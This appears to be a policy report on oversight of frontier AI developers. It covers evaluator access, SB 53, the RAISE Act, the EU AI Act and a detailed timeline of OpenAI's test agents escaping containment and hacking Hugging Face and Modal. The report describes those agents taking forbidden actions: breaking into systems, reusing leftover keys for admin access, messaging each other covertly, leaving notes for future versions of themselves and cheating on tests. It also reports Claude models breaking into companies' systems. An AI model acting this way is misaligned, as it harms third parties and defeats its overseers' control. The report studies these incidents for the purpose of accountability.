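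If an agent steals the answers to a test, investigators might search its training data and find thousands of exercises in which cheating earned a reward. They could then train a copy without those exercises, an experiment researchers call an ablation. If the copy doesn't steal, they have probably found the cause. If it still steals, fixing those exercises would not stop the next model from stealing.

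According to The Decoder, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts. The METR and Redwood staff who looked into the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises.

There is also too much material for people to read. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 77 years. Investigators will have to use AI models as readers too, and a model from the same family as the model under investigation may share its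 blind spots. Using a competitor's model would reduce this risk.

Outside investigators can improve detection even before they start reading a developer's files. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search had found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff preparing files for METR then found transcripts that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which was seven months old.

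### Who controls the access

The main weakness of all this work is that the developer decides whether it happens. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these might require an accountant to step aside.

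Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic also far outnumbers the evaluators, with about 5,600 people on LinkedIn, or more than 900 for each of the six METR employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation whose work is studying unreleased models depends on their developers for access, whoever funds it.

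Even a slight reluctance to offend can make a favourable review much less informative. If one model in five is dangerous, and a frank reviewer approves 90% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If fear of losing access leads the reviewer to approve 60% of the dangerous models, that chance rises to 14%, but the public sees the same approval.

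So far there is little sign that METR has suffered for its criticism. It said in May that Anthropic hadn't made its case, and in October Anthropic gave METR desk space. This counts against the more cynical version of the worry. But METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion each time, and nobody knows how Anthropic, or any other developer, would treat a reviewer who told it that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use.

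A developer can also let reviewers see everything and then limit what they tell others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

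This falls well short of what Cotra, who works at METR, argues for in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety, since companies' claims are mostly too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, researchers with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

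Her last point applies to the November assessment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outside scientists are most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

### Why developers set limits

Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has merit, because a detailed account of how Claude speeds up research at Anthropic might help a less careful company do the same, and so hasten what METR was worried about. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

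Giving outside evaluators access also creates security risks, because a small non-profit like METR that holds secrets from several leading developers is an attractive target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and, in a second incident, probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Outside evaluators can also cause accidents, so those who switch off a powerful model's safeguards to see what it will do need to be at least as careful as the developer. All four break-ins that Anthropic investigated happened during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The AI Security Institute has stopped enabling internet access by default since the Mythos 5 incident.

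These are good arguments for vetting evaluators, making them work in secure rooms and delaying some publications. None of them requires the developer to choose its own evaluators or make the final decision on redactions. A referee with the necessary clearance could settle disputes over particular passages.

### Other ways to arrange scrutiny

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Who pays | Main weakness |
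|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators the developer invites | The developer | Donors or the developer | The developer can end it |
| A legal right of access | Legislators | Whoever the law names | Someone must settle disputes over secrets |
| An accident-investigation body | The law, once an incident has occurred | Taxpayers | It usually starts after the harm |
| Pooled funding | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | All developers | It removes only the financial pressure |
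| A government institute | The developer, where testing is voluntary | Taxpayers | It depends on ministers as well as developers |

A legal right of access would address the central weakness most directly. A law could let a public body choose the evaluator and guarantee minimum access, such as four weeks with any model a developer plans to use for its own research, including the model's chain of thought. Access alone wouldn't be enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

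An AI investigation board could be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand records after a plane crash but can't fine an airline. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. People can therefore be more candid with its investigators. The board relies on help from the aircraft's manufacturer, and an AI investigator would similarly need help from the developer's engineers. But a plane crash is hard to hide, and a developer may be the only one who knows that its model has misbehaved. Developers would therefore have to be required to report incidents, or an AI board would mostly investigate those the press had already covered.

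Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would hire the evaluators. A 0.1% levy on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million. American listed companies already pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors. Pooled funding would change little for METR, since donors already pay for its work. It would matter more for commercial firms that might otherwise compete for a developer's business by being agreeable. Anthropic's other evaluators include the large consulting company Accenture.

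Government institutes have public money and some standing of their own. The AI Security Institute published its findings about Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic's analysis followed in October, alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so readers could compare two accounts of the same incident. Yet the institute had no more success than a private evaluator in getting GPT-5's full reasoning for its sabotage tests.

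The other arrangements work much better when a legal right of access supports them, but passing one into law will take time. Until then, evaluators could also ask for a contractual right to announce publicly when a developer has refused, narrowed or ended their access, and what they were trying to examine at the time. The developer could still deny them access, but regulators and reporters would know where to look.

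## Regulators, attorneys general and courts

Only the state can force a developer to produce evidence, pay a penalty or change what it is doing. An outside evaluator that a developer turns away can do little except tell people, but a developer that ignores a judge's order can face daily fines, and its executives can go to jail. However, the state uses most of these powers after a developer's decision has taken effect, and it often learns about the decision from somebody else.

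### When each power takes effect

An attorney general, the chief law officer of an American state, can usually demand a company's documents while deciding whether to sue. Once a case is under way, each side can obtain the other's relevant records and question its executives under oath. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to stop or change something, before any harm has happened. The person asking for one normally has to show that serious harm is likely and that money couldn't repair it later. This is hard to show for an unreleased AI model, because the best evidence is on the developer's computers.

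| Tool | What it does | When it usually takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a transaction | Blocks a deal or attaches conditions to it | Before the decision |
| Binding safety framework | Turns a company's promise into a legal duty | Before, if the promise covers the decision |
| Report on a new model | Tells the public about risks and tests | At release |
| Incident report | Warns a regulator | After the incident, perhaps before the next decision |
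| Demand for documents | Brings out internal records | Usually after |
| Injunction | Orders a company to stop or change something | Before or after |
| Fines, damages and prosecution | Punish the company or compensate victims | After |

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer in the United States still needs no licence to train or release a model.

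### What California's SB 53 requires

Legislators face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 follows an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state can check what they claim.

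The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains four main duties:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages internal use.
- A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
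- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

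The framework is the only one of these that can stop a decision in advance, because a company that breaks a promise in it breaks the law. But the company writes the promise and can change it. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification, so it could drop a promised sabotage test, start using the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. Other harm counts only if it is large enough to meet the act's definition of a "catastrophic risk". A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and steal its data without the developer having to report it.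 Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, calls the omission a mistake.

Some of the gaps in SB 53, California's AI safety law, came from bargaining. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI opposed the bill but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

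Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large developers are subject to them. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it much closer to SB 53.

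New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in reporting speed and staffing. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements, renew them every two years and share the cost of the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can therefore pay for experts without an annual fight over the state budget. However, legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits, so the office will still depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

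The EU AI Act covers companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show that it meets the act's requirements some other way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list the code's deadlines for serious incidents:

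- two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that analyzes the root cause. SB 53 has no comparable requirement to find out why an incident happened.

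The code requires developers to have independent outside evaluators assess each new model before release, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. METR had ten for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
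| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%, or $1.5 billion. A California judge could find several violations in one case, but it would take 1,500 to match the EU maximum.

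The European Commission also has stronger powers over the model itself. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine companies that refuse. But the act mostly doesn't cover models used only inside a company, so a developer could use one to design its successor for months before the Commission had any power over it.

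### What the 10^26 threshold leaves out

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations.

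Anthropic as a company could still be covered, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that the largest Claude models exceed this threshold. If even one did, Anthropic is covered, but most of SB 53's duties apply to particular models and so would not extend to its smaller ones.

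| SB 53 rule | Does it apply to a frontier developer's smaller models? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No |
| Report at release | No |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No |
| Incident report | Voluntary |
| Ban on misleading claims about a model's catastrophic risks | No |
| Protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower provisions cover any "foundation model", a broader term with no computing threshold.

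Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later uses better methods to train a second with 6 × 10^25. The second is better at hacking, and the company retires the first. The company is still a frontier developer under SB 53 because of the model it no longer uses, but it can release the more dangerous one without a report. If the company had never trained the first model, the law would not apply to it.

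A company could also use its largest model to write training data for a smaller one. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and tune the smaller model but doesn't mention the computing power used to produce the data.

Despite the exemption, Anthropic publishes long reports on many models, so the public still has information about Claude. But outsiders can't easily tell which reports the law requires. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders may have thought the law covered models that were below the threshold.

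California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the threshold to 10^25. This tenfold cut would probably help for a while, about two years if better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year.

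A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on computing power, but a company learns what its model can do only after training it. It knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. A sensible law could use both, requiring companies to run tests if they use more than a set amount of computing power and basing the required safeguards on the results.

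### How charity law changed OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general can sometimes act against AI developers using laws that aren't about AI. OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and attorneys general have long been responsible for protecting charitable assets. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise its ownership so that investors could hold ordinary shares (a recapitalisation), it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. Billions of dollars in promised investment depended on the recapitalisation.

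In October 2025 both attorneys general let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted a series of conditions:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.
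- At least two of the non-profit's directors, including the head of the safety committee, must not sit on the company's board.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These substantial gains came before the decision took effect, and the attorneys general did not have to prove that any model was dangerous. OpenAI needed something from them, so it had a reason to settle their concerns quickly.

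The value of the halt power depends on the committee's information and its willingness to use it. The 2023 revolt by OpenAI's staff showed that directors can have a clear legal right to act and still be unable to use it. The conditions let the non-profit share most of its directors with the company it supervises, and the attorneys general can't inspect every launch. Charity law gives them much less power over Google, Meta and Anthropic, which were never charities. A future law could similarly attach safety conditions to some other valuable permission, such as approval for a very large data centre.

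### Florida's lawsuit and claims by injured users

Consumer law applies to any company that sells to the public. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state is seeking damages and an end to the practices. Prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

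A consumer case is manageable for a court because the judge only has to decide whether OpenAI misled customers about a product it sold them, not how likely AI is to escape human control. The case could also reveal the internal warnings, if they exist, which would help people with quite different concerns. But a consumer case can't cover a model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers, because nobody has bought it.

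People who say a chatbot injured them or a relative can sue too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility but introduced parental controls the following month. The suit probably contributed to that change, though the company was also facing press coverage and questions from politicians. In a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. A settlement compensates a family sooner, but it can mean that outsiders never see the internal evidence.

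Private suits require an injured plaintiff, so they can do little about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. They can also discourage caution. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued four developers over their leaders' public support for slowing AI down.

### Federal policy and state laws

President Trump's administration has favoured voluntary agreements with developers and a single national policy. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or persuade Congress to override it. In July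 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

The administration has since paid more attention to the most powerful models. In 2026 it set up a voluntary pre-release review and got six companies to sign the White House accord. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted the president as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

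These positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or light. There is also a reasonable case for acting nationally, since federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks, and a company may soon have to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen. Federal experts test some models before release, so Governor Gavin Newsom's office goes too far in accusing the administration of a "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight". But those tests are voluntary, and the president needs Congress to create new penalties for companies that refuse them.

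SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to spare developers duplicate reports by letting them follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. A national standard could therefore replace part of the state law without leaving a gap, but the federal government would have to write one first.

### Where regulators get their leads

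State officials seldom discover problems inside AI companies themselves. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the non-profit that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of breaking SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can compare a company's framework with what it has published, but checking whether it ran a promised test on an internal model takes an insider, an evaluator or a demand for records.

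Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. If an outside researcher and a developer disagree about whether an incident happened, the office has to read the developer's account but can ignore the researcher's. Requiring it to read both would add little work.

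The reports the office receives are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. This protects security details, but reporters and evaluators who know about an incident won't be able to tell whether the developer reported it. The office could publish the date of each report and the company's name without revealing how an attack worked.

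### Where regulators fall short

Regulators and developers hire from the same small pool of experts. By the time Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53 came out in November 2026, one contributor had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, but a regulator's analyst who hopes to work for a developer may give advice that is easier on developers.

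Delay is a bigger problem for decisions that are hard to reverse. In the earlier example of a company that would hand its research to a new model in three weeks, a report on day 15 would leave the state six days to understand the problem and act. New York's deadline would leave 18 days. In both states the deadline starts to run only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't read its logs can legally stay silent for longer. Lawsuits take longer still, and California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

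A company may profit from breaking a rule even when it is sure to be fined. If it can launch a model a week early by skipping a test it promised to run, and the extra week brings in $20 million, a $1 million fine leaves it $19 million better off. The bad publicity may cost it more than the fine, which is another way the state depends on the press.

Jurisdiction limits every regulator. SB 53 also applies to companies outside California, but a California court would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no staff or property in the United States. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state may therefore have the least influence over a model's military uses.

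### California's proposals for stronger powers

California Governor Newsom vetoed tougher AI rules in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new ones (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published two months later, describes the resulting framework. The state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing both during training and before release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

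These powers would allow oversight early enough to change a decision. Independent testing during training could give officials months of warning instead of days. A shutdown order would still not stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.

AB 1 would put embedded evaluators and an emergency shutdown power into law. Mowshowitz also describes a second bill, SB 27, that would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both. Both are still proposals, and legislators could weaken them, as they did SB 53 before it passed.

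### Would tougher rules help large companies or China?

Many fixed costs of regulation fall hardest on small companies. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Large developers can therefore support strict rules in public and benefit when rivals drop out. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

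Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. But a law can add a revenue test, as SB 53 does, and save its most expensive duties for the largest companies. The drawback is that a small company can also train a dangerous model. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. A law could reasonably require fewer reports from small developers but give them the same duty as large ones to stop using a model that had failed a serious safety test.

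The argument about China depends on what the rule requires. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a new law delays each generation of models by two months. If Chinese developers don't wait, the lead is gone after three generations. Losing it would be serious if a less careful developer then trained the most powerful model, and American officials would have less influence over how anyone used it.

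But publishing a framework or reporting an incident doesn't delay anything by two months. Singer and colleagues describe "striking advances" in AI during the year after SB 53 passed, so the law has not visibly held developers back. Rules that require companies to secure their model weights may protect the American lead, since a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the research without doing it.

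The worry is much more serious for a cap on self-improvement, because it would slow the research itself. Such a cap would avoid this objection only if China accepted a similar limit, and the US Constitution bars California from negotiating a treaty.

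## The Hugging Face attack: one incident followed from discovery to lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of the AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not intended this and did not notice for days. Over the next four months, the case came to involve unnamed employees, reporters, outside investigators, members of Congress and the attorneys general of 16 states.

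### The first 128 days

The days in the table count from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face. Many of the July dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so they rely on the company's own account.

| Date | Day | Event | Link | Who moved it forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | 0–2 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | None | Nobody yet |
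| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has hacked it | Detection and disclosure | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI gets an alert and starts to stop the tests | Detection and first correction | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and they compare evidence | Disclosure and verification | Both companies |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI says publicly that its agents did it | Disclosure | OpenAI |
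| 24 July | 13 | Reuters reports that OpenAI had missed the attack for days | Disclosure | Unnamed sources and reporters |
| 25 July | 14 | OpenAI stops training and running the main model involved | Correction | OpenAI |
| 28 July | 17 | The cloud company Modal confirms a second victim | Disclosure | Modal and reporters |
| August | 21–51 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI, and Alabama demands documents | Verification | State officials |
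| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | Verification | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| About 30 September | 81 | California demands documents | Verification | California's attorney general |
| 16 November | 128 | California sues | Judgement, still to come | California's attorney general |

OpenAI's board is missing from this list. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the technical report mentions it only at the end, as one of the bodies overseeing safety while the company makes repairs.

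### How two companies found the same attack

Hugging Face did the most to move the case forward. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had fixed the vulnerabilities, reported the attack to law enforcement and published what it knew, although it could not tell which model the agents used.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model Hugging Face could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A victim with less expertise might have taken weeks to reach the same point, or never have noticed the attack.

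Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Reuters reported in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) that the company noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. Engadget, citing Reuters in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, says Hugging Face posted publicly about the attack before OpenAI realised what had happened. California goes further in its lawsuit and says OpenAI claimed to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

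By OpenAI's account, its monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems on 19 July, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

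These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's alert came from within the company, but its staff already knew from Hugging Face's disclosure that someone had attacked the platform. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Each company had part of the information needed to trace the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that his company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If Hugging Face's staff had recognised the OpenAI server by 16 July, they could have called OpenAI four days before the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agent.

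On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. A clean-up on 16 July would probably have removed the keys before then, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended on 13 July.

### Warnings before the attack

The delay that mattered most came before 11 July. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times:

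| Date | Days before the break-in | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 46 | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The technical report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | 14 | An alert that responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | 6 | Evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

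Detection worked on 27 June, and responders also learned that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The chain then broke at judgement, when on-call staff decided that nobody needed to stop the test. It also broke at internal disclosure. OpenAI acknowledges that when it rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

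A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so on-call staff who stopped every test at the first alert would stop many harmless ones. But by 5 July the agents had gone well beyond the test and taken over a real service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later, without establishing why so many separate agents had worked together. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

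The 14 days after the June alert were probably the most valuable lead time in the case. OpenAI would have lost some research time by stopping the test, but it needed no law, court or outside expert to do so. Outsiders could not have pressed for this because they did not know the test existed.

### What reporters and state officials added

OpenAI said in a public statement on 21 July that a model had gone to extreme lengths to pass a test. Critics quickly objected to this emphasis on the AI's actions. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it deflected blame from OpenAI, because people had chosen to turn off some of the model's safeguards. The distinction matters because a court can question an executive about that decision but cannot impose consequences on a model.

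Reporters then uncovered facts that changed how people judged OpenAI. Reuters revealed how long the company had failed to notice the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed on 28 July that the agents had also hacked a Modal customer's environment. OpenAI later confirmed this in its own report and said the agents had not compromised Modal's platform itself.

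Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later said the company had refused to answer.

State officials had stronger tools. In August, attorneys general from 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. OpenAI had already blocked the hacking test involved, so the last demand mainly pressured the company not to restart it.

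The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, also mistakenly refers to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July. According to OpenAI, the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. An official who thinks the danger began with a product launch may write a rule about launches, which would not have prevented this attack.

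Alabama used its consumer protection law to demand documents from OpenAI. One request in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent "left notes apparently for future versions of itself". OpenAI was legally required to answer the request. Reuters could not demand the notes itself, and without its report Alabama might never have known to ask for them.

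Another of Alabama's requests could backfire. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Investigators need those names to find witnesses, but OpenAI has to compile the list, so its lawyers will have it too. The state could reduce the risk by asking for the complaints first and confidentially contacting the employees who made them.

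### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
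- They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running AI models.
- OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The difference matters little, because nearly all the records the investigators read came from that final week. Either way, the review left out the warning of 26 May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It also excluded the company's investigation and planned repairs.

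The volume of evidence was also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. If each investigator had spent ten hours a day on site doing nothing but reading the agent records, they would have had about eight minutes for each one. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading and warned that these readers were often unreliable.

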